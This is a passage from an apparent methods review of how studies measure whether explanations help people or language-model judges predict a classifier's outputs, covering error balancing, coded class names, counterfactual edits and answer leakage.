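| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. Between 100% and 85%, it could have dropped by anywhere from zero to about 15 points. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and a test designed to show that differences are small ruled out a fall of ten points or more. Baer and colleagues take this to mean that there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which heatmaps lose most of their use for prediction.

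Few participants scored near the mean of .690. With fully correct heatmaps, scores clustered in two groups, one at high accuracy and the other near chance. Some people worked out how to use the heatmap and others never did. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above .75. Worse heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

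Because outside knowledge was useless here, a high score is better evidence that a person learned from the heatmaps and feedback than it would be in a study of familiar objects such as barns and flagpoles. It is less clear what they learned, since 11 of the 23 most accurate people in the fully correct group named a wrong pattern or none. They may have learned to associate the shape under the highlight with a class without realising that this was the rule. At 85% correctness, some people also named the right pattern but predicted less accurately. Of the 17 who named it, only eight correctly predicted at least 80% of the test items.

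The unfamiliar task kept participants from relying on knowledge of the subject, but they still brought general ideas about what an AI might look for in a line on a graph. Across all four groups, 126 of the 200 participants named a wrong characteristic, such as the curve's overall trend, how much it varied or where the highlight fell. Another 37 found no pattern or described only the heatmap.

Every group saw a heatmap, so estimating the benefit of correct ones requires guessing how people would have scored without any. If they would have scored 50%, the fully correct heatmaps added 19 points. The way the researchers built the curves makes 50% plausible, but they did not measure it. If people could have reached 56% by betting on the tallest peak or the deepest valley, the fully correct heatmaps added 13 points, and the least correct ones made people do worse than they would have with none.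 Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether heatmaps that were 70% and 55% correct lacked useful information or drew people's attention away from the decisive feature.

The remedy also makes the study somewhat less realistic. The simulated AI was always right, so its decision boundary and the task's were identical. Participants never had to predict an output that they believed to be wrong, which in practice is often the whole difficulty. A doctor who wants to anticipate a diagnostic model's mistakes has to set her own diagnosis aside. In the barn and flagpole experiment, the explanations helped mainly by getting people to set their own judgement aside similarly. A study with meaningless curves cannot detect that kind of help, or the help a person gets from seeing a highlighted weathervane and realising that something has gone wrong.

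Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. An unfamiliar task works well for testing whether people can extract information from a type of explanation, but poorly for predicting how much the explanation will help experts, who will bring their own priors to the task. Baer and colleagues suggest a follow-up that varies the correctness of the AI separately from that of the explanation, which would restore part of the missing difficulty. Participants would still need an independent way to judge the right answer in order to notice when the AI was wrong.

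### Hiding the names of the classes

A less drastic remedy keeps the real task but replaces the class names with codes, so participants must predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tested this in the most detail, using language models as participants.

One study replicated and extended ConSim, a protocol that some of the same researchers had introduced in 2025. A language model, the simulator, reads a description of a classification task and up to 20 texts with a classifier's outputs, sometimes with explanations. It then predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. The classifier is right on half of the 40 texts chosen for each round and wrong on the other half. The tasks included sorting news articles, judging film reviews and inferring people's professions from their biographies.

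The researchers tested attributions, rationales and concept-based explanations. Concept-based explanations break a network's internal activity into components and describe each by the words most associated with it. For example, one component that counted towards the output "dentist" had the description "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth".

In the most basic condition, the simulators received only the task description and the real class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Always giving the true label would score about 0.5, because the classifier was wrong on about half the examples. Even a simulator that matched every correct output would have to match 40% of the errors to reach 0.7. The simulators had never seen the classifier's outputs, so they must have been making many of the same mistakes. Some of these may be ambiguous cases, such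 as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's.

Adding explanations changed little. Concept-based explanations typically raised scores by one to three points for three of the four simulators. Rationales did not reliably help any simulator, and attributions reliably helped only Qwen-3.5-9B. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations. Averaged over the settings, any two versions of the instructions, with or without examples and explanations, led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time.

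Two results suggest that the simulators were mostly solving the task themselves. On film reviews, simulators given only the class names chose the true label more than 90% of the time. In all versions, simulators matched the classifier on about half of the reviews, much like someone who could judge a review but never thought about the classifier. The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a component with relevant words about dentistry, while another gave words about professors and scholarships and marked them as counting against "dentist". The average score was .712 with both methods.

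Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's outputs, even when they disagreed with them, did not help. It generally lowered their scores.

Poché and colleagues tentatively call this a shortcut hypothesis. The explanations might instead contain little useful information, or the simulators might fail to use the information they contain. The clearest gains came on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. That fits the hypothesis, because a simulator that cannot easily solve the task has more reason to use the explanation. However, the gains could also be clearest there simply because harder tasks leave more room for improvement.

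#### What happens when the names disappear

Replacing the class names with codes is meant to stop simulators from solving the task themselves. A simulator that doesn't know which code means "surgeon" cannot answer from the biography alone and has to work out the codes from the examples and explanations. Differences between explanation methods become larger when codes are used.

The highest-scoring explanation contained no information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues created a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which "explains" each output by naming its class. When the simulator saw real class names, this amounted to explaining "surgeon" by "surgeon", and the baseline scored only 0.002 above no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. When codes replaced the names, the simulator could learn from the baseline that Class_0 goes with "surgeon", solve the task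 as before, and translate its answer into the code. The baseline then scored 0.022 above the best real method and 0.138 above no explanation.

A real explanation can raise participants' scores in the same way. The words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" describe a component inside the classifier, but they also reveal which code means "dentist". Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough, because synonyms and related words also reveal what the codes mean. So the researchers recommend including a baseline like classes-as-concepts whenever a study uses codes. An explanation that cannot beat this baseline may only have helped participants decode the class names.

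#### Does this apply to people?

The argument about codes applies to human participants too, since it doesn't depend on the participant being a language model. A person who reads three glowing film reviews marked "Class_1" will quickly guess what the code means, with or without an explanation. After that, the code is only a minor inconvenience. An explanation that helps people work out the code sooner will raise their accuracy, especially if they see few examples.

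The experiment with barns and flagpoles contained a human version of this problem. For 213 participants, Yang and colleagues replaced the names with "Category A" and "Category B". All of these participants saw example images, because the labels would have meant nothing without them. But people who see two photographs of barns under "Category A" can infer that A means barn. Codes therefore keep people from using what they know only if the classes are unfamiliar, and using unfamiliar classes is already the first remedy.

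A gain of one to three points for language models is not an estimate of the gain for people. The simulators were small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Their training data very likely included these tasks, and perhaps the same texts, whereas most human participants have not memorised film reviews and their labels. People may also use explanations that don't affect a simulator's answers, or ignore ones that do. For the same reasons, the finding that instructions to imitate the classifier backfired may not hold for people.

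Results from people independently support the general pattern. Participants who predicted an image classifier's outputs without help matched 85% of its correct outputs but only 33% of its errors. This projection is weaker than some simulators showed on film reviews, but it is in the same direction.

Researchers who want to keep a familiar task can measure people's priors. Yang, Folke and Shafto used a group who saw no explanations to find the typical expectation for each photograph. A more direct method is to ask every participant both what the right answer to each item is and what the model will output. When the two answers differ, the participant is not projecting their own answer onto the model. If explanations make predictions more accurate on those items, better task-solving cannot be the whole reason. But asking both questions reminds participants that the model may disagree with them,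 which could weaken belief projection in the control group too, so some participants should get only the second question.

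## Which test items should be used, and how many should be model errors?

Participants can score well by answering the task themselves instead of predicting the model, but only when the model is usually right on the items shown. Researchers control this through the items they choose, so many include far more model errors than the model would make in ordinary use. For a task with two outputs, making half the items model errors is a sensible default, but the share can change the size and even the sign of an explanation's measured benefit.

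### How the share of errors changes the score

As before, let *a* be the share of test items that the model gets right, and *p* the share of those on which the participant matches its output. Let *e* be the share of the model's errors that the participant matches by giving the same wrong answer. Then:

*simulation accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × e*

A participant who knows nothing about the model but answers a two-choice task with 90% accuracy will match 90% of the model's correct outputs and 10% of its errors. If the model is right on 80% of the items, the participant scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If it is right on half of them, the participant scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, the same as a coin toss.

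Error balancing means fixing the share of items that the model gets right, usually at half. At that share, skill at the task doesn't affect how well people score at predicting the model. Someone who answers only 60% of items correctly also scores 50%, because each correct output they fail to match is offset by a model error they do match. Balancing therefore protects both the baseline and the comparison between conditions. In the earlier loan example, the attributions that merely reminded people about missed payments would not have raised scores on a balanced set.

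Colin and colleagues balance their items this way and treat any score above 50% as a sign that participants understand something about the model's rules. That inference holds only if people's own answers are as accurate on the items the model gets wrong as on the rest. The loan officer who relied on high salaries as the classifier did matched 95% of its correct decisions and 75% of its errors. She would score 85% on a balanced set without knowing anything about the classifier.

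On a balanced set, *e* is at least twice the score minus 1, because *p* cannot exceed 1. For the simulators of Poché and colleagues that scored 0.7, *e* is at least 0.4.

Wrong labels can also raise *e*. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs are mislabelled. The classifier identifies those 10 correctly and makes 40 real mistakes on the others, so it appears to make 50 errors. The mislabelled photographs are 1% of the total but 20% of the apparent errors. In a two-choice test, a participant who recognises 90% of objects matches the classifier on nine of the 10 mislabelled photographs and four of the 40 real mistakes, which makes *e* 26% instead of 10%. Their score on a balanced set rises to 58%. Researchers should therefore check the labels of the errors they select.

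### A good model and a bad one

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) varied the share of test items the model got wrong by changing the model. The 123 participants read a question and a Wikipedia passage, then selected the words they expected the model to give as its answer. After each prediction, they saw the model's actual answer.

One model had learned to answer questions and got about 75% of the 120 test questions right. The other had learned to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appears, and got about 15% of the same questions right. Some participants also saw the 10 words with the highest attribution scores, computed either from plain gradients or from integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

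| | Good model: matched its output | Good model: gave the true answer | Bad model: matched its output | Bad model: gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 46% | 16% | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% | 58% | 22% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 81% | 69% | 6% |

Without explanations, people gave the true answer about equally often for both models. The 29-point gap in their simulation accuracy was therefore due almost entirely to differences between the models, rather than to what people had learned. Even with feedback, they didn't learn the bad model's rule.

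The true-answer columns also help interpret the gains. With the good model, integrated gradients raised agreement with the model's outputs by 39 points and agreement with the true answer by 42, so the highlights may simply have shown people where the answer was. With the bad model, people matched the model's outputs more often but gave the true answer less often. People getting better at the task cannot explain that gain in agreement with the model.

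The ranking of the two methods also reversed. Integrated gradients led by five points for the good model and trailed by 11 for the bad one. A researcher who had tested only the good model would probably have recommended integrated gradients, even though it did worse when people could not rely on their own answers.

The error share may not be the only cause of the reversal, since the two models also work differently and one attribution method may suit a word-matching rule better. The highlights also stayed visible on the test questions, so they could reveal the answer. González and colleagues tried another way to separate the model's answers from the true ones, adding distractor sentences that fool models but not people to the passages. With plain gradients, participants gave the good model's output 49% of the time and the true answer 60% of the time, so many were evidently still answering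 the question themselves.

Scoring answers against the truth can make explanations look harmful when they lead people to agree with a wrong model. In *ProtoTEx* (2022), people judged whether a text contained propaganda, and the researchers set the classifier's accuracy on the texts at 0%, 50%, 75% or 100%. People were right 59% of the time without help. When the classifier was always wrong, their accuracy fell to 38% with explanations and 26% with both explanations and the classifier's output. If every judgement counts as a yes or a no, their agreement with the classifier therefore rose from 41% to 62% and 74%. This was not a simulation study, but the same responses would have looked like a success if people had been asked to predict the classifier's output.

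Some studies use only model errors as test items. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people guessed which wrong label an image classifier had given, and visual explanations lowered their accuracy in both experiments. Using only errors makes *a* zero, so the score equals *e* and every item helps measure whether people can predict what mistake the model made. But participants also learn from the task that the model was wrong, which is what a user most needs to find out.

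### Balancing the outputs as well

Even when half the test items are model errors, participants can score well by giving the same prediction every time. If a loan classifier errs only by rejecting good applicants, a set of 20 items might contain 10 wrongful rejections, five correct rejections and five correct approvals. A participant who always predicted "reject" would score 75%.

The remedy is to use equal numbers of all four combinations of output and true label, as Hase and Bansal did. With "approve" as the positive output, the 20 applications would be:

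| | Should be approved | Should be rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier approves | 5 true positives | 5 false positives |
| Classifier rejects | 5 false negatives | 5 true negatives |

A participant who always predicts "approve", always predicts "reject" or always gives the true label now scores 50%. An uninformed participant can still score higher by making the same mistakes as the model, because balancing the cells doesn't control which errors they contain.

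*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) uses equal numbers of true and false answers because, if most answers were "true", participants might come to expect "true" and do better for a reason unrelated to the explanation.

### Getting back to the natural error rate

Accuracy on a balanced set of items does not measure how well people would predict the model in ordinary use. To estimate that, researchers can measure accuracy separately on the model's correct outputs and its errors, then weight each accuracy by how often that type of output occurs naturally. The same weighting works for a design with four cells.

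The experiment with barns and flagpoles supplies real numbers. Examples and saliency maps lowered the share of correct outputs that people matched by 6.4 points, and raised the share of errors that they matched by 11.5 points. The overall change is therefore *a* × (−6.4) + (1 − *a*) × 11.5:

| Share of items the classifier gets right | Change in simulation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | +2.6 points |
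| 64% | 0.0 points |
| 80% | −2.8 points |
| 90% | −4.6 points |

For a classifier that is right 80% of the time (Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier was 81% accurate), the same explanations would make people's predictions slightly worse overall, though they would still help people notice errors. Someone deciding when to double-check a model may care mostly about the 11.5-point gain, while someone who just needs to anticipate its everyday outputs should care about the overall loss.

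A single number cannot serve both of these people, so the two accuracies matter more than the exact share of errors in the test.

Balancing makes the natural-rate estimate less precise. With 10 correct outputs and 10 errors, the estimate for a model that is right 90% of the time depends almost entirely on the 10 correct outputs. If scores vary equally on both kinds of item, the 20 balanced items give about the same precision as 12 randomly sampled ones. But 20 randomly sampled items would contain only about two errors, too few to show whether people can predict the model's mistakes.

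### What balancing costs

Reweighting works only if the chosen errors are typical of the model's errors, and a typical sample is hard to collect when the model is accurate. Finding 50 errors from a model that is right 99% of the time takes about 5,000 labelled inputs. Researchers can instead choose classes that the model often confuses, like the two kinds of fox in one of Colin and colleagues' tests, but the result then applies only to those classes. People may need an unusual amount of help with them, or may confuse them as often as the model does.

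Reweighting also assumes that people would predict the same way if errors were rarer. But participants who know that the model is wrong on half the items can use that knowledge in their predictions. For example, a set might have 10 easy items, of which the model gets eight right, and 10 hard items, of which it gets two right. A participant who knows all the true labels could score 80% without any explanation by predicting the true label on the easy items and the opposite label on the hard ones.

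This would be a poor strategy outside the study, where the model is right 90% of the time. When the items are reweighted to match that accuracy, the model is right on about 69% of the hard ones. Predicting a model error on every hard item would then give 80% accuracy overall, while always predicting the true label would give 90%. The participant has learned something about the test set that would make their predictions worse elsewhere.

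Keeping the balance secret doesn't remove the problem if participants get feedback, since they will gradually discover that the model is often wrong. Hase and Bansal used a screening test to confirm that participants understood the balance before the study began. Everyone then starts with the same knowledge, so the explanation cannot get credit for revealing that errors are common. Knowing the balance may also make people more willing than usual to look for reasons to disagree with their own judgement.

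### When the easy strategy is to repeat the answer

In counterfactual simulation, the participant already knows the model's output for the original input. Predicting the same output for the altered input requires no understanding of the model, and it is usually correct when the edit is small. If a fifth of the altered inputs change the output, this strategy scores 80%.

The arithmetic is the same as for errors. Let *f* be the share of altered inputs that flip the model's output, *s* the participant's accuracy when the output stays the same and *c* their accuracy when it changes:

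*simulation accuracy = (1 − f) × s + f × c*

If participants repeat the original answer 80% of the time, regardless of the alteration, then on a two-choice task *s* is 80% and *c* is 20%. An explanation might make them more hesitant in general, so that they repeat the original answer only 60% of the time, but still don't know when the output will change. If 35% of the items flip, their accuracy falls from 59% to 53%. If 65% flip, it rises from 41% to 47%. If half flip, it stays at 50%, which is the argument for balancing flips.

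Hase and Bansal gave each altered input a 50% chance of keeping the model's original output. They generated 10,000 small edits of each input and randomly picked one that produced the output they needed. The edits to film reviews swapped words for similar ones and often produced sentences that no reviewer would write, such as "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Hase and Bansal still consider such inputs interesting, since the model has to produce an output for them. That is fair if the goal is to understand the model's behaviour on all inputs, but less so if it is to help people who will only see real reviews.

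A study that balances flips still needs to balance model errors. If half of the altered inputs flip the model's output but the model is right on 90% of all altered inputs, participants can ignore its original answer and predict most of its outputs by solving the altered items themselves.

### Seven ways to alter a question

Hong and Roth held the explanations fixed and varied the alterations, so their study is the most direct evidence on how much this choice matters. They collected a language model's answers and explanations for yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For the human study, they chose 50 questions answered by GPT-4, now an old model, and altered each in seven ways.

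Three of the seven versions came from language models, which had instructions to write a follow-up question whose answer they could confidently guess from the original answer. The other four followed ideas from linguistics:

- changing a premise, for example by turning a question about the king of France into one that supposes the country has a president;
- replacing a key term with a related one;
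- replacing a word such as "all" with a stronger or weaker one such as "some";
- adding one or two supporting facts.

The participants were 28 volunteers, all university students with good English, most of whom used language models often. They saw the original question, the "robot's" answer and the altered question, then rated their confidence, predicted yes or no, and wrote their reasons. They were instructed to predict the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong, and to guess if they had no idea. In a second phase, they also saw the explanation.

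| Alteration | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | How often the model's answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise changed | 36% | 40% | 53.4% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 52.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 49.7% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | 51.7% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | 40.1% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% | 34.9% |
| "All" or "some" adjusted | 82% | 84% | 39.7% |

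The last column describes the study's larger collection of questions, so it is only a rough guide to the 50 in the human study. Still, people did best on the three types of alteration that changed the model's answer least often. Without explanations, participants scored 61.4%, which is not far above the roughly 54% they would get on the larger collection, averaged over the seven types, by always guessing that the model would keep its original answer.

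On changed premises, people scored below the 50% expected by chance. They must often have expected an answer to change when it stayed the same, or to stay the same when it changed. The reported accuracies do not show which of these errors they made.

The choice of alteration also affected the apparent benefit. A study that only added facts would have reported a six-point gain, while one that used only GPT-3.5's questions would have reported a two-point loss. But each accuracy is based on 100 questions, and treating the two phases as separate samples gives each difference a standard error of roughly six or seven points. The ranking of gains is therefore weak evidence, though the differences in baseline accuracy are far too large to be chance. The overall gain of two points could also be chance, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

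Participants' written reasons suggest why the alteration could matter. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but helped less when the alteration changed a condition they did not discuss. Explanations also sometimes misled participants. For example, one participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred what the model would answer about police officers.

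### Judges that may decline to guess

Hong and Roth also ran the test with two language models as judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations improved the models' accuracy much more than people's. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose by an average of 30.2 points with chain-of-thought and 31.5 with post-hoc rationales, while GPT-4.1's rose by 14.9 and 15.6 points.

Much of the difference from the human result may come from a scoring rule. The judges could answer "cannot guess", which counted as wrong, while people had to choose yes or no. The weaker judge's results for GPT-4's chain-of-thought, on questions that GPT-4 had written, show the effect:

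| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which the judge guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The judge's accuracy rose by 33 points over all questions but by only four on the questions it chose to answer. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, it would have scored about 69% without explanations and 85% with them, a gain of 16 points. The same calculation reduces the stronger judge's gain from 15 points to seven.

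Willingness to guess also distorts the comparison between alterations. Explanations barely helped the stronger judge on questions with added facts. It was already guessing on about 95% of these questions, so it could not gain much by guessing more. This is a better explanation than limited room for improvement, which Hong and Roth propose because the judge's accuracy without explanations was already 62.7%. That still left 37 points to gain, and when the judge predicted Llama-3.3's answers to these questions from post-hoc rationales, its accuracy rose only from 29.6% to 33.1%.

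The alteration that showed the largest benefit differed across the three kinds of evaluator. For the weaker judge, it was most often replacing a key term. For the stronger judge, adjusting "all" or "some" was among the best and adding facts was the worst. For people, adding facts showed the largest benefit. Hong and Roth suggest that alterations with larger gains test explanations more informatively, but a gain can also be larger because the judge answers more often.

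### Anchoring on the original answer

Hong and Roth measure how much the judges relied on repetition with an anchoring rate, the share of altered questions for which the judge predicts the same answer the model gave to the original. They subtract the rate without explanations from the rate with them, so a negative number means the judge repeated answers less often with explanations. They repeat the calculation using only questions the model originally got wrong, where they consider repetition clearly undesirable.

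With GPT-4's explanations, the anchoring rate fell in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge, explanation type and alteration. The largest fall, 24 points, was on questions with changed premises. When GPT-4 had answered the original question wrongly, the rate fell by 20 to 30 points on questions written by language models and by less on the others.

The pattern is less clear for the other models. Anchoring on wrong answers rose slightly for five of the seven alterations with the stronger judge and Llama-3.3's post-hoc rationales. Six of the seven pairs of figures reported for the stronger judge on GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought match GPT-4's to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

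A judge can repeat the model's original answer too rarely. The model kept its answer on about 65% of the questions with added facts, so a judge that repeated the original on only half of them would be repeating too little. Repeating a wrong answer can also be correct. If a classifier wrongly rejects an applicant and the researcher changes only his street name, the right prediction is probably still "reject". Calling repetition undesirable here makes the assessment depend on the true label, which the test is supposed to ignore. Reporting accuracy separately for unchanged outputs (*s*) and changed outputs (*c*) would show directly whether an explanation helps people tell the two apart.

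### Using real cases instead of edits

Researchers can avoid artificial edits by pairing inputs that already exist. Mayne and colleagues paired similar cases from their datasets and presented this as an improvement on the ad hoc edits of earlier work. Researchers can also ask two questions about the same text. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth built 1,204 such pairs from questions about Wikipedia passages. The two questions usually have different answers, so repeating the first answer rarely works.

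The study with the new items also reached a different conclusion about explanations. In the study with altered yes/no questions, chain-of-thought and post-hoc rationales helped the judges about equally. With paired questions, chain-of-thought raised the share of exactly matched answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, and post-hoc rationales raised it by only 3 to 4.5. The models, the judge and the scoring also changed between the studies, so the difference may not be due to the items alone. But the advantage of chain-of-thought over post-hoc rationales clearly does not carry over from one set of items to another.

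*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a sharper disagreement. Language-model simulators read transcripts of a model's behaviour and predicted what it would do on altered versions of the input. Explanations written by two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of the five simulators, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the Qwen models further, the new explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, had found gains for all 18 models they tested. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the tasks may explain the difference. Researchers could test this by giving the same simulators explanations from the same models on both sets of items.

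## Can the explanation give the answer away?

Balancing the test items doesn't help if participants can read the model's output off the explanation. Suppose the loan classifier has rejected an applicant, and a participant must predict the decision from the application and a LIME display. The display shows a starting value of 0.55, a weight of −0.45 for missed payments, a weight of +0.10 for income and a predicted probability of approval of 0.20. The participant sees that 0.20 is less than one half and answers "reject", which she could do without understanding any of the features.

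Explanations that give the answer away cause leakage, which happens easily with real displays. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal tested included the weights, their sum and the predicted output. Deleting the predicted output wouldn't solve the problem, because the participant could add up the other numbers. If the starting value were removed too, she could still infer the likely prediction from a long negative bar beside a short positive one. She has to think about how the classifier uses "missed payments" and "income" only if the display highlights them without showing their signs.

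Prose explanations can reveal the answer in the same way. A rationale that ends "so the risk of default is too high" gives away the rejection, and one that lists only the applicant's failings nearly does.

If explanations accompany the test items, a card with the word "reject" on it would beat every real explanation. (The classes-as-concepts baseline of Poché and colleagues exploits a related weakness, by giving away what coded class names mean.)

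### Where the explanation appears

The most direct design shows the explanation alongside the test item itself, as Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed for forward simulation. Hase and Bansal count three earlier studies that did this, including the VQA study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. High accuracy in this design shows that people can work out the output from what they are shown, but they may have learned nothing they could apply to another case. Low accuracy is more informative, because people who cannot predict an output even with its explanation in front of them are not learning much from the explanation.

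A researcher can instead explain only a separate set of learning items, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test. Participants see the outputs for these items anyway, so an explanation that reveals them does no harm. To do better on new items, participants must have learned something that also applies to those items. But a failure to improve is harder to interpret. Hase and Bansal's participants could not look back at the learning items, and some had trouble remembering what they had learned. An attribution may also be correct for one applicant and irrelevant to the next.

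In counterfactual simulation, the explanation accompanies the original input, so it can repeat the original output without revealing the output for the altered input. The participant must work out whether the stated reasons still apply after the change, and sometimes the explanation doesn't help with that. In one of Hase and Bansal's items, the classifier had labeled a film review positive, and the Anchors rule gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that output. The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and did not imply the correct prediction, which was "negative".

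This placement reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out. An explanation might still mention the altered case, which is a real risk when the "alteration" is a second question about the same text.

### The case for explaining the test item

People often see an explanation alongside the case it explains. A loan officer, for example, reads the attribution for the applicant she is assessing. She doesn't have to memorise attributions for earlier applicants and apply them to a new one. Many methods are also presented only as ways to explain a single output, so testing whether their explanations transfer to other items goes beyond what is claimed for them.

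This is a good argument for keeping explanations visible, but a weaker one for asking people to predict the explained output, because the loan officer can usually see that output too. She may instead need to predict how the classifier would treat the applicant if he cleared his debts, which is a counterfactual question.

Explanations can also stay on screen without revealing much of the answer. Baer and colleagues' heatmaps, for example, showed people where to look but not which class to predict. If an explanation can't be limited in this way, researchers can add a group who see the explanation without the input. This group's accuracy shows how well people can predict the model's output from the explanation alone.

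In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict a classifier's output on the same items that were explained to them. InterroLang is a chat system that answers questions about a text classifier. The researchers tried it with three classifiers: one answered yes/no questions about a passage, one flagged offensive tweets, and one labelled lines of dialogue by their function, such as asking or informing. Six people took part in the simulation test. Four had co-written the paper, and two were students who had used the system earlier in the study.

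Each person received nine items, three per classifier, and saw explanations in random order until they felt ready to predict the classifier's output. Accuracy ranged from 84% on items where they had seen an adversarial example (a small edit that makes the classifier err) to 94.74% where they had seen a rationale. Feldhus and colleagues report no baseline without explanations. The question-answering classifier was right 72% of the time and the tweet classifier 81%, so someone who always answered with the true label would have matched their outputs about that often.

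The explanations could have given away the predicted label. The system wrote its rationales from both the text and the classifier's output. In a sample conversation printed in the paper, the adversarial and counterfactual responses both display the predicted label, and Feldhus and colleagues do not report whether they hid it during the test. They may well have hidden it, since accuracy was lowest with those two types of explanation and should have been close to perfect if the label had been visible.

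The ranking of explanation types means little. People saw about four explanations before each prediction, so the 94.74% for rationales also reflects the other explanations on the screen. There were only 54 items, and most of the participants had built the system. The test shows that people who know the tool well can usually infer an output from several explanations of it, but it cannot show how much the explanations added.

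### Do rationales win by stating answers?

Hong and Roth's study with paired questions, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the counterfactual placement. The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw an explanation of a small open-weight model's first answer and predicted the model's second answer. Some explanations were rationales that the models wrote themselves. The others were verbalised attributions, for which an algorithm altered parts of the passage to find which mattered most to the answer, and a template turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

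The gains below are percentage points of exactly matched answers.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Important evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Post-hoc rationale | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most important sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
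| Chain-of-thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Chain-of-thought ranks first, but a quoted sentence does far better than a post-hoc rationale, so rationales as a class don't beat attributions. The attribution results also depend on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, the gain for Llama from the most important sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from chain-of-thought was still 17.9.

Very little of the chain-of-thought gain can come from restating the first answer, because the judge has already seen it. Post-hoc rationales, which are meant to justify that answer, barely help.

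An explanation can also give away the model's answer to the *second* question. In an example the paper presents as a success, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge guessed 1890. The judge then read in the model's reasoning that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but not an Eastern one, and correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. The judge hardly needed to understand the model to predict this, because the reasoning had directly addressed the second question.

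The judge may also not have seen the passage. The formal description of the experiment lists the passage among the judge's inputs, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, any explanation that quotes or summarises the passage gives the judge facts it had no other way to get. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy for Llama by 4.5 points.

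Hong and Roth's best check was to give the judge one model's chain-of-thought and ask it to predict another model's answers. They report that Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. That comparison confounds the source of the reasoning with the model being predicted, because predictions of Mistral's answers improved less whichever model's reasoning the judge saw. With the predicted model held fixed, its own reasoning helped more than another model's by an average of 3.1 points for Llama, 1.5 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. Another model's reasoning therefore provides about nine tenths of the gain. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

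Hong and Roth also trained a small "student" model to imitate each model's answers, with or without its explanations, then tested the student without explanations, so none could leak the answer during the test. Training on chain-of-thought improved imitation of Llama by 15.3 points but of Mistral by only 3.3, less than the 4.3 points from Mistral's post-hoc rationales. They think the gains from chain-of-thought are hard to attribute to answer leakage alone. That seems right, but a student trained on step-by-step reasoning may have become better at answering the questions.

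Chain-of-thought's advantage in this experiment is therefore mostly evidence that it contains useful facts about the passage. A cleaner comparison would show the judge the passage in both phases and report separately the items where the rationale happens to answer the second question.

### Adjusting the score for leakage

Hase, Bansal and two colleagues proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. A simulator, which can be a person or a language model, predicts the model's output in three conditions: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation counts as leaking on an item if the simulator gets the output right from the explanation alone. The researcher calculates the gain from adding the explanation to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking items, and takes the plain average of the two:

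*LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)*

Suppose rationales for 100 loan decisions leak on 90 of them:

| | Items | Right from application alone | Right with rationale as well | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 | 90 | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 7 | 4 | −30 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 94 | +24 points |

The ordinary gain is 24 points, but LAS is zero. The rationales help when they reveal the decision and mislead when they don't, and LAS weights these two groups equally, so the 90 leaking items don't outweigh the other ten.

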